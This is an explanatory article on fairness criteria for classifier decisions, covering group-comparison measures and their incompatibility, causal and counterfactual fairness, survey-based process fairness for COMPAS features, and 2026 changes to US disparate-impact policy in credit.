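# Process-Based and Counterfactual Fairness Criteria for Classifier Decisions

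## Classifier decisions, group comparisons and causal models

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, courts in the United States use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and health systems use them to choose patients for extra care. Mistakes in these decisions can harm one race or sex more than others, and researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of a fair classifier.

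Most of these definitions are outcome-based measures, which compare decisions or errors between groups, such as the approval rates of men and women, without considering how the classifier reached its decisions. Process-based criteria set requirements for how a decision is made, including which information the classifier uses, whether it applies the same reasoning to similar people, whether race or sex influenced the result, and whether the person concerned can contest it. The distinction is older than machine learning. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, connect it to substantive and procedural justice in moral philosophy. They give the example of a music school, which can be judged by whom it admitted or by how its committee decided. American anti-discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate impact, meaning unequal results, from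 disparate treatment, meaning unequal handling.

### A loan decision

A bank that wants to automate its lending starts with records of past loans. For each borrower, it has features (X), such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and a label (Y), the recorded outcome that the classifier should predict. Y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The bank then trains the classifier by using a program to search for the rule that best predicts the recorded labels from the features.

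For a new applicant, the rule normally produces a score first, say an estimated 0.74 probability of repayment. The bank picks a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and approves everyone above it. The decision is usually written Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for approval and Ŷ = 0 for rejection. If the score is useful, raising the threshold reduces bad loans but also rejects more people who would have repaid.

The protected attribute (A) is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions should not wrongly depend on. The features may include it. Even if the bank deletes it, other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about it, as a postcode does in a city with segregated housing.

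The label also needs care, because it is only what somebody recorded. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. A resident with no arrests may have committed a crime without being caught, and people are caught more often in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

### Three comparisons between groups

Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 200 past loans, 100 from each of two groups, for which it already knows who repaid. In group 0, 50 borrowers repaid, and in group 1, 20 did. The share of borrowers who repaid is the group's base rate, which is 50% for group 0 and 20% for group 1.

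| Borrowers | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, classifier approves | 40 | 16 |
| Repaid, classifier rejects | 10 | 4 |
| Defaulted, classifier approves | 10 | 4 |
| Defaulted, classifier rejects | 40 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The classifier's accuracy, the share of borrowers it classifies correctly, is 80% in group 0 and 92% in group 1, although it approves far fewer members of group 1. The three standard group comparisons use the same eight counts to measure different things.

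Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of approval given membership of group 0, which is 50 out of 100, or 50%. For group 1 the probability is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The classifier fails the criterion because the two probabilities are not equal.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same label:

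P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1 this is the true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the classifier approves. It is 40 out of 50 in group 0 and 16 out of 20 in group 1, so 80% in both. For y = 0 it is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the classifier approves. It is 10 out of 50 (20%) in group 0 and 4 out of 80 (5%) in group 1. Equalized odds therefore fails, because a defaulter from group 0 was four times as likely to be approved as one from group 1. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which the bank meets because it requires only equal true positive rates.

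Predictive parity turns the condition around and starts from the decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

This quantity is the positive predictive value, the share of approved borrowers who repaid. It is again 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in group 0 and 16 out of 20 in group 1), so predictive parity holds. Tang et al. and Kusner et al. use a stricter version that also covers rejections. This version fails because 20% of rejected applicants repaid in group 0 (10 out of 50), compared with 5% in group 1 (4 out of 80).

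The bank can change its decisions to equalize one of these measures, but each change makes another unequal. To equalize the false positive rates at 20%, it could approve 16 defaulters in group 1 instead of 4. Only half of the 32 people approved in that group would then be repayers, which would violate predictive parity. Alternatively, it could cut approvals in group 0 to 20 people, 16 of them repayers. Approval rates and predictive values would then match, but a repayer would have a 32% chance of approval in group 0 and an 80% chance in group 1.

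When base rates differ, a classifier generally cannot satisfy all three criteria. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that predictive parity then rules out equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can correspond to the same probability in each group and have the same average across groups among people with the same label only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

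Chouldechova's proof takes one line of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group 0 the right side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group 1 it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, which match the rates in the table. If a classifier approves some repayers and has the same PPV and TPR in two groups with different p, their false positive rates must differ unless the PPV is 100%, meaning that no defaulter gets a loan in either group. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even a score that only comes close to meeting all of their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

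Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, set out when each pair of criteria can hold together if base rates differ, using the stricter form of predictive parity. Equalized odds and predictive parity hold together only for a perfect predictor. Demographic parity and predictive parity never hold together. Demographic parity and equalized odds hold together only if the score carries no information about the label. A mortgage example in Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, fits this last case. The bank has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repay, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 200 repay. The classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, so it satisfies both criteria but predicts repayment no better than a lottery.

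The modern results grew out of a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the person, whereas in lending it gives them a loan. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score satisfied predictive parity. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, both sides' figures could be correct. Matsui Smola and Smola trace the dispute to researchers of the 1960s and 1970s who defined fairness for school and employment tests and found that their definitions conflicted.

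These comparisons use only the label, the decision and the protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they don't depend on the features or the form of the rule. Restricting how race or sex may influence a decision also requires an account of what causes what.

### Causal models

A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define it as three sets (U, V, F). V contains the observed variables. U contains the background variables, which are unobserved and not influenced by any observed variable. F contains one function for each observed variable, called a structural equation, which computes that variable from its direct causes. The model can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop.

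Take an admissions test. An applicant's score depends on their preparation, which nobody observes, and on whether they had coaching:

score = preparation + 5 if coached

Suppose also that the school coaches only applicants whose preparation is at least 60, and that half of the applicants have a preparation of 65 and the other half have 55. The diagram has arrows from preparation to coaching, from preparation to score, and from coaching to score. Preparation is the background variable.

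In the observed results, coached applicants score 70 and uncoached applicants score 55, a gap of 15 points. Coaching accounts for only 5 of those points. The other 10 arise because the school chose the better-prepared applicants for coaching. Finding the effect of coaching requires setting it instead of observing it. In the model, this means replacing the equation that decides who gets coaching with a fixed value, an operation called an intervention. If everyone is coached, the better-prepared applicants score 70 and the others 60, for an average of 65. If no one is coached, they score 65 and 55, for an average of 60. The difference is 5 points, as the score equation implies.

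The notation distinguishes observation from intervention. P(score | coached) describes the scores of people who happened to have coaching, while P(score | do(coached)) describes the scores that would follow if somebody coached everyone. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

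### Counterfactuals in three steps

An intervention concerns a whole population, but complaints about unfair treatment usually concern what would have happened to one person if something had been different. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for that person under such a change. Calculating it from a causal model takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose a coached applicant scored 70. Finding what they would have scored without coaching takes three steps. Abduction means inferring the applicant's background from the evidence. Coaching added 5 of the 70 points, so their preparation was 65. Action means setting coaching to "no", so the school's rule for assigning it no longer applies. Prediction means running the equations again with the inferred background, which gives a score of 65. In symbols, score_{coached←0}(u) = 65, where u is this applicant's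 background.

That answer differs from the 60 points that the population would average if nobody had coaching. The average comes from an intervention, which used the preparation of all applicants, whereas the counterfactual used what the score of 70 revealed about this applicant. Kaddour and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that an intervention keeps the original distribution of the background variables and a counterfactual updates it with what has already happened.

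Often the evidence does not determine a single value for the background. In a different model, the school assigns coaching by lottery, and coaching adds 10 points for half of the people and nothing for the rest, so the average gain is still 5. A coached applicant with 70 points had a preparation of either 60 or 70, depending on whether coaching helped them, and would have scored that same number without coaching, never 65. The model gives each possibility a probability that depends on how common each level of preparation is. Two models can therefore give the same average effect of coaching but different effects for a particular applicant.

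No one can settle the matter by observation either, because the same applicant never sits the same test both with and without coaching. Kusner and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both describe specifying the structural equations as a strong assumption, and any fairness criterion based on counterfactuals depends on it.

### Four families of process-based criteria

Some criteria restrict which inputs a classifier may use. The simplest, fairness through unawareness, forbids explicit use of the protected attribute, so a bank can comply by deleting that column from its data. Stricter rules also bar proxies for the protected attribute, or bar features that people consider improper grounds for a decision. Checking compliance with these rules requires a list of the classifier's features and, for proxies, some knowledge of how those features relate to race or sex.

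Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions, so someone must first define how similar any two applicants are for the decision at hand. Newer versions also compare how the classifier reached those decisions, using feature attribution, which splits a prediction into a contribution from each input feature.

A third family of criteria limits the causal influence of the protected attribute, which plays the role that coaching played in the test example. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. Path-specific fairness applies this requirement only to the causal paths that people judge unfair, so it needs a causal model and a judgement about each path.

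Contestability criteria concern whether a person can learn the reasons for a decision, appeal it, or change the result after it is made. Recourse, the last of these, consists of the changes a rejected person could make to obtain a favourable decision. For example, one applicant with a score of 0.66 might pass a 0.7 threshold by paying off a credit card, while another with the same score might need ten more years in the same job. A table of approvals and defaults would not show this difference.

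## The argument that outcome comparisons miss how a decision is reached

The main argument for process-based criteria is that no comparison of attributes, labels and decisions is enough to establish that a decision was fair. It has four steps:

1. An outcome-based measure depends only on the joint distribution of attribute, label and decision, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs.
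2. Different decision processes can produce the same joint distribution.
3. Some of those processes wrong people and others do not.
4. So no outcome-based measure, and no combination of such measures, is sufficient for fairness.

If two processes produce the same distribution of outcomes, every outcome-based measure gives the same result for both. If one process wrongs people and the other doesn't, that result must be mistaken about one of them. These two steps are mathematical and easy to check. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which is the moral claim that one of the processes does wrong people and the other doesn't.

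### Two lenders with identical figures

Two lenders each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 50 people would repay and 50 would default. The first lender approves anyone with a clean payment history. The second does the same for men but approves a woman only if her husband has a steady job.

Suppose all the women are married and the two tests predict repayment equally well. Of the 50 women who would repay, 40 have a clean payment history and 40 have a husband in steady work. Of the 50 who would default, 10 pass each test. The men's payment histories follow the same pattern, so each lender approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters in each group.

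| Measure | Calculation for each group | First lender, men and women | Second lender, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50 of 100 applicants | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 repayers | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 defaulters | 20% | 20% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 40 of 50 approved | 80% | 80% |

Both lenders satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. They can meet all three because men and women have the same base rate here. Anyone with only these figures would have to treat the two lenders alike.

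The lenders do not approve the same women, however. Suppose the two tests are independent among female repayers and among female defaulters. Then 32 of the female repayers pass both tests, 8 have only a clean payment history, 8 have only a husband in steady work, and 2 have neither. Among the female defaulters, the corresponding numbers are 2, 8, 8 and 32. The second lender therefore rejects 16 women with clean payment histories because of their husbands' work, while every man with a clean history gets a loan.

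A decision process can also differ between groups without changing anyone's decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They call this procedural bias and point out that it gives the two groups different incentives. It is harder to say who was wronged here, since both applicants got the loan. The complaint would be clearer if both took on more debt, because the model might then reject only one of them.

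Collecting more data and comparing men and women with the same payment history would expose the second lender, which approves all 50 men with a clean history but only 34 of the 50 women with one (68%). However, this comparison uses a feature as well as the attribute, label and decision, so it is not the kind of measure that the argument is about. It also requires someone to decide that payment history is the right thing to hold fixed. That kind of choice mattered greatly in the dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s.

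### The same data from two causal structures

Even a complete record of the features may not show how a score arises. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios in which the most accurate score has the same joint distribution with the attribute A and the label Y, but different causes. For convenience, they let A and Y take the values 1 and −1, with half the population in each group and Y = 1 meaning repayment.

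In Scenario I, group membership affects the chance of repayment, which is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. The lender has two features. X₁ might be the languages spoken at home, and it reveals a person's group exactly. X₂ might be a record of financial activity. It equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1, so it is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two:

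R* = X₁ + X₂

The odds of repayment, meaning the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting, depend only on the sum a + x. For a member of group a, the odds are e^(2a) before anyone looks at the financial record. A record of X₂ = x multiplies them by e^(2x), giving e^(2(a + x)).

Scenario II has one feature, X₃, which might be income. Group membership affects income, and repayment depends on income alone, with odds of e^(2X₃). The most accurate score is R* = X₃. Within each group, Hardt and colleagues give income the same distribution that X₁ + X₂ has in Scenario I. A given score then occurs equally often in both scenarios and carries the same chance of repayment.

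An applicant from group 1 with a score of 1.5 has a 95% chance of repaying, and one from group −1 with a score of −0.5 has a 27% chance. In Scenario I, both have the same financial record, X₂ = 0.5, and the whole gap comes from their group. In Scenario II, they have different incomes, and the lender never used their group. Hardt and colleagues describe the score in Scenario I as "profiling" in a sense, and say that the one in Scenario II does not seem directly discriminatory.

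Neither score satisfies equalized odds, and in both scenarios the remedy is to replace R* with R* − A. In Scenario I this leaves X₂, so the lender stops using group membership and the two applicants both score 0.5. In Scenario II it leaves X₃ − A, so the lender starts using group membership, and two people with the same income get different scores. A regulator who enforced equalized odds would therefore remove a group adjustment in one scenario and introduce one in the other, even though the data are identical.

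Access to all three features would not distinguish the two causal structures, because the same records, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, can fit both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what. Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds cannot prove that a classifier is fair or unfair, and they recommend it as a way to find problems that need investigation.

### The objection that only results matter

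Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they may doubt that a process can wrong anyone in itself. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) defend a consequentialist approach to algorithms, with diabetes screening as one example. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk, and some who would benefit from a test don't get one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that if using race can help patients, a rule against using it needs a better justification than the fact that it concerns race.

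The two lenders seem to support the objection. They make the same number of good and bad loans, so their profits are equal if the loans are the same size. Economists use the term taste-based discrimination for a decision maker who gives up profit to avoid dealing with some group. Their complaint is about the lost profit, and the second lender loses none.

But a consequentialist can count outcomes other than who gets a loan. Under the second lender, a woman gains nothing by paying her bills on time, and she may lose access to credit if her husband loses his job. These are bad results that appear nowhere in the attribute, the label or the decision. A consequentialist who counts them can agree that the second lender's process is worse, and accept the argument's conclusion for that reason.

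Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject the standard group comparisons as tests of fairness. They argue that whether error rates are equal depends more on how risk is spread within each group than on whether the decisions help or harm its members. They use "outcomes" to mean people's welfare, and they class most formal fairness definitions, including equal error rates, as largely concerned with process. Their objection is therefore to process-based criteria, and it is not a defence of outcome-based measures.

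The two views can disagree about a third lender, which approves a woman only if she passes both tests. It approves 34 women, of whom 32 repay. Compared with the first lender, it loses 8 good loans and avoids 8 bad ones, so it makes more money if a default costs more than a repaid loan earns. The 8 women who would have defaulted may also be better off without the debt. A consequentialist has to weigh these gains against the harm to the women the lender turns away, and could decide in the lender's favour. A defender of fair process would reply that the 16 women rejected despite clean histories still have a valid complaint, whatever other people gain, because men with the same record get loans.

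Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might favour a process on principle, or might think that fair procedures create trust and so lead to better results later. The second view depends on evidence about how people respond to procedures, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that the moral basis of the popular formal definitions often remains unclear, and they prove that many of those definitions lead to Pareto-dominated policies.

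The example of the two lenders makes it plausible that a process can wrong people, but it does not show which formal criterion describes the wrong. One reader may object that the second lender used an irrelevant feature, another that it applied different standards to men and women, and a third that a woman would have been treated differently if she had been a man. These objections lead to different criteria, which need separate arguments.

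### What outcome comparisons can still do

The argument does not rule out that a measure can be necessary for fairness without being sufficient. Even someone who thinks equal rates are never required can treat unequal rates as a warning. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that wants to reject Black applicants and does so by estimating default risk from ZIP codes and ignoring everything else it knows. In their example, Black applicants live mostly in areas with high default rates, but within each area Black and white applicants default equally often. The score is therefore calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default at the same rate whatever their race.

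Neither calibration nor a check that race is not among the inputs would reveal this bank's discrimination. A comparison of approval rates would immediately suggest it, because the bank rejects nearly all Black applicants. Outsiders often have to start with such a comparison because, as Hardt and colleagues note, companies frequently keep the formula and the training data private.

Applying the same standard to everyone does not guarantee similar results. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a single cutoff of 620, which lenders commonly applied to prime-rate loans. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely to reach the cutoff than white or Asian people. The score was also less accurate for minority groups than for white people. A lender using this cutoff would treat applicants consistently, but that leaves open whether the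 standard is a good one and whether the lender should do something about the gap.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment limits it by government bodies, and federal and state statutes limit it by private companies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that a policy generally complies with these limits if it uses neither the characteristic nor an obvious proxy for it. The second lender would violate them, even with equal approval rates, because it applies a different test to women.

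Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which severely limited how many Black employees were eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful.

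The legal doctrines match the two kinds of fairness measure only approximately. A disparate-impact case begins by comparing results, but its outcome depends on whether the employer or lender had a good reason for the practice, which is a question about process. Legal scholars also disagree about the doctrine's purpose. Some think it exists to prevent harmful results. Others think it helps courts catch deliberate discrimination behind a neutral rule, so to them unequal results matter as evidence of how someone made the decision.

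### Federal policy at the end of 2026

The federal government abandoned disparate impact in credit in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by lenders, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" that supported disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule also states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. In the rule's summary, the CFPB (2026) relies on its powers under the Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law.

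The bureau based its reasoning on the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. It concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

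The same rule tightened the restrictions on treatment. Lenders can run special purpose credit programmes for groups with particular needs, but can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define those groups. Federal credit regulation now prohibits the explicit use of these characteristics even when a lender intends to help, but does not prohibit a neutral practice because of its results. The argument from the two lenders supports only part of that position, because it gives a reason to look beyond results but doesn't justify ignoring them.

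Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (August 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as other federal agencies had.

These decisions leave in place the statutes that allow such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) noted in May that mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws were unchanged. The CFPB's rule therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending.

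The rule also faces challenges in court. One lawsuit, in the federal court for the District of Columbia, asks the judge to set it aside, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. NCLC, which helps to represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

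## Rules about which information a classifier may use

Fairness through unawareness, the simplest process-based criterion, keeps the protected attribute A out of the classifier's inputs:

Ŷ = f(X), where X does not contain A

Two applicants with the same features then get the same decision whatever their race or sex. The lender that judged women by their husbands' jobs fails the test, because it has to know an applicant's sex to choose which standard to apply.

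### How proxies defeat the rule

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' bank, which screened out Black applicants by ZIP code, would satisfy this rule. Such a substitution works better the more closely the proxy follows the group. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from group 1 live in a city's northern district, as do 10 of 100 from group 0. A lender that rejects everyone from that district turns away 90% of group 1 without using group membership. American banks did much the same when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods of poor and minority residents. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, explains that the practice was called redlining because a bank could draw a red line around such areas on a map.

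This can happen without anyone intending it, because a training program gives weight to whatever helps predict the label. If the label is related to group membership, features that reveal the group will often be useful. Banning the postcode removes only one of these features, and several weak proxies can replace a strong one. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each of three features indicates a person's group correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others within each group. Choosing the group that most of the three features indicate is then correct about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). With five such features, the figure rises to 94%.

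A rule against every proxy would exclude almost everything a lender wants to know, including income. Leaving out the protected attribute can also cause harm. The diabetes model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian Americans. In Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness example of red cars and insurance premiums, bias arises because the insurer leaves race out.

Rules about inputs also do not fix a badly chosen label. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes an American health tool that used the predicted cost of patients' care to measure how sick they would be. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care costs less. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%.

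### Approval of every feature

Since so many features are proxies to some degree, someone has to decide which ones a classifier may use. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, proposed asking people. They define the process fairness of a classifier as the share of people who consider every one of its features fair to use. If U is the set of people asked and U_f is the set who consider feature f fair, then for a classifier with the feature set F:

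process fairness(F) = |⋂_{f∈F} U_f| / |U|

The intersection ⋂ contains the people who belong to all of the sets U_f, and the vertical bars give the number of those people. A person who objects to even one feature is not counted.

Suppose a lender asks ten people about income, years in the current job and postcode.

| Respondents | Income | Years in job | Postcode | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
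| 1, 2, 3 | Unfair | Fair | Fair | No |
| 4, 5, 6 | Fair | Unfair | Fair | No |
| 7, 8, 9 | Fair | Fair | Unfair | No |
| 10 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| Approval | 70% | 70% | 70% | 10% |

If ten people judge a classifier that uses three features, and a different three people object to each feature, then each feature has 70% approval but only one person in ten approves of all three. If the same three people had objected to every feature, approval of the set would have been 70%. In general, approval of a set can't exceed the approval of its least popular feature, and it can fall as low as 100% minus the sum of the percentages who object to each feature (here 100 − 30 − 30 − 30 = 10). A survey that reports only the percentage for each feature therefore doesn't show how many people accept the whole classifier.

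People may change their minds when they learn what a feature does. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, use three measures to allow for this:

- Feature-apriori fairness uses people's judgments before they know anything about a feature's effects.
- Feature-accuracy fairness replaces U_f, for any feature that raises accuracy, with the set of people who consider the feature fair if it does so.
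- Feature-disparity fairness replaces U_f, for any feature that widens the disparity between groups, with the set of people who consider the feature fair even so.

Suppose postcodes improve accuracy, and respondents 7 and 8 in the lender's survey accept them for that reason. Approval of postcodes then rises to 90%, and approval of the set rises from 10% to 30%. If postcodes also widen the gap between groups and respondent 10 objects to them for that reason, feature-disparity fairness is zero.

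The second and third measures need a test of whether a feature has the relevant effect. In 2018 Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared a classifier that used only that feature with one that used none. The difference had to be at least 5% of the gap between using no features and using all of them. If accuracy was 56% with no features and 68% with all of them, a feature would have to add 0.6 percentage points on its own. A feature can pass this test even if it adds nothing when combined with the other features. Their 2016 version compared the full classifier with the same classifier minus the feature, which is closer to what a respondent would probably want to know.

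### What people said about COMPAS

For the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about nine features in ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. For each feature, respondents said whether it was fair to use in estimating the risk of reoffending. They then answered again assuming that using the feature made the estimate more accurate, and again assuming that using it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk.

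| Feature | Fair | Fair if more accurate | Fair if it widens disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
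| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

When using a feature made the classifier more accurate, twice as many respondents approved of using race, and a majority approved of using gender. Fewer respondents approved of each feature when using it led to disparity, but most still accepted all of the criminal-record features.

The 2018 study surveyed 200 workers and found the same broad order. It also covered 30 features for predicting who was carrying an illegal weapon, taken from the New York police's records of people they had stopped and questioned. Respondents were more willing to accept the use of suspicion of a violent crime than of "acting furtively", and least willing to accept features such as sex and race.

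COMPAS itself relies on a much longer questionnaire. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about ten of the questionnaire's topics. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was fair to use each topic in deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The table gives the answers of the 196 respondents from Mechanical Turk, counting 5 to 7 as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair.

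| Topic | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
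| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

None of these topics is race or sex, so fairness through unawareness would allow all ten. Yet a majority considered it unfair to use five of them. Nearly everyone accepted the use of a defendant's own record, while only about a quarter accepted the use of family and friends' records. The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the topics similarly but agreed with one another less.

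Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had people rate eight properties of each topic, such as whether it was relevant, private or under the defendant's control. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47. Whether a topic would disadvantage a protected group, or was a result of belonging to one, had no significant effect. A single statistical model predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk judgments from these ratings, which suggests that people reason in similar ways but disagree about the facts. They disagreed most about causes, including whether a topic results from membership of a protected group. This disagreement is also a problem for criteria that require an agreed causal model.

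Albach extended the survey to 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers and six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. A model trained on answers about one kind of decision predicted about 80% of the fairness judgments about another. In most cases, the belief that a feature improves accuracy predicted those judgments better than the seven other properties combined. These surveys may therefore measure, in large part, people's beliefs about what predicts well, and data can show that such beliefs are wrong.

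### Choosing features under a limit on unfairness

A designer can use the survey answers to choose a classifier's inputs. Define unfairness as 1 minus process fairness, and let t be the largest share of objectors that the designer will tolerate. The task is then to find the feature set S that solves

maximize accuracy(S) subject to unfairness(S) ≤ t

Nine features give 2⁹ = 512 possible sets, few enough to train a classifier on each and pick the best, but 30 features give about 1.1 billion. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues avoid this search by using the way their unfairness measure grows. Adding a feature never reduces the number of objectors, and it adds no more new objectors to a large set than to a smaller set within it, because some people who dislike the feature may already have objected to another. Functions with such diminishing additions are called submodular, and fast approximate methods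 exist for them. Accuracy is only roughly submodular, so the usual guarantees don't strictly apply, but the solutions came close to the best ones wherever an exhaustive search was possible.

On the COMPAS data, a limit of t = 0 allows no features. As the limit rises, the method first selects the number of prior offences, which improves accuracy sharply, and then adds the charge and juvenile felonies, which improve it slightly. At a limit of 0.55, it drops those two and uses only prior offences and age. Age predicts reoffending well but uses up most of the permitted objections, so few other features fit within the limit.

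The 2016 paper gives the accuracy figures:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Approval of all its features |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 100% |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 95% |
| Most accurate | 68.1% | 12% |

The most accurate classifier used age, gender, race, prior offences and two kinds of juvenile record. Its approval was 12%, well below the 21% for race alone, as in the example with ten respondents. Using only prior offences lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points but kept about three-fifths of the improvement over using no features.

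Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured disparity by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants to the gap in false negative rates, which gives a number from 0 to 2. In both the COMPAS and the police data, classifiers whose inputs had high approval also had small gaps. The reverse did not hold, since the most accurate COMPAS classifier had a total gap of only 0.23 although few people approved of its inputs.

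Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute the link between approval and small disparities to their data, because the features people accepted had little statistical connection with race. They do not expect the link to hold everywhere. In a segregated city whose residents accepted the use of postcodes, a classifier could have high approval and a wide disparity.

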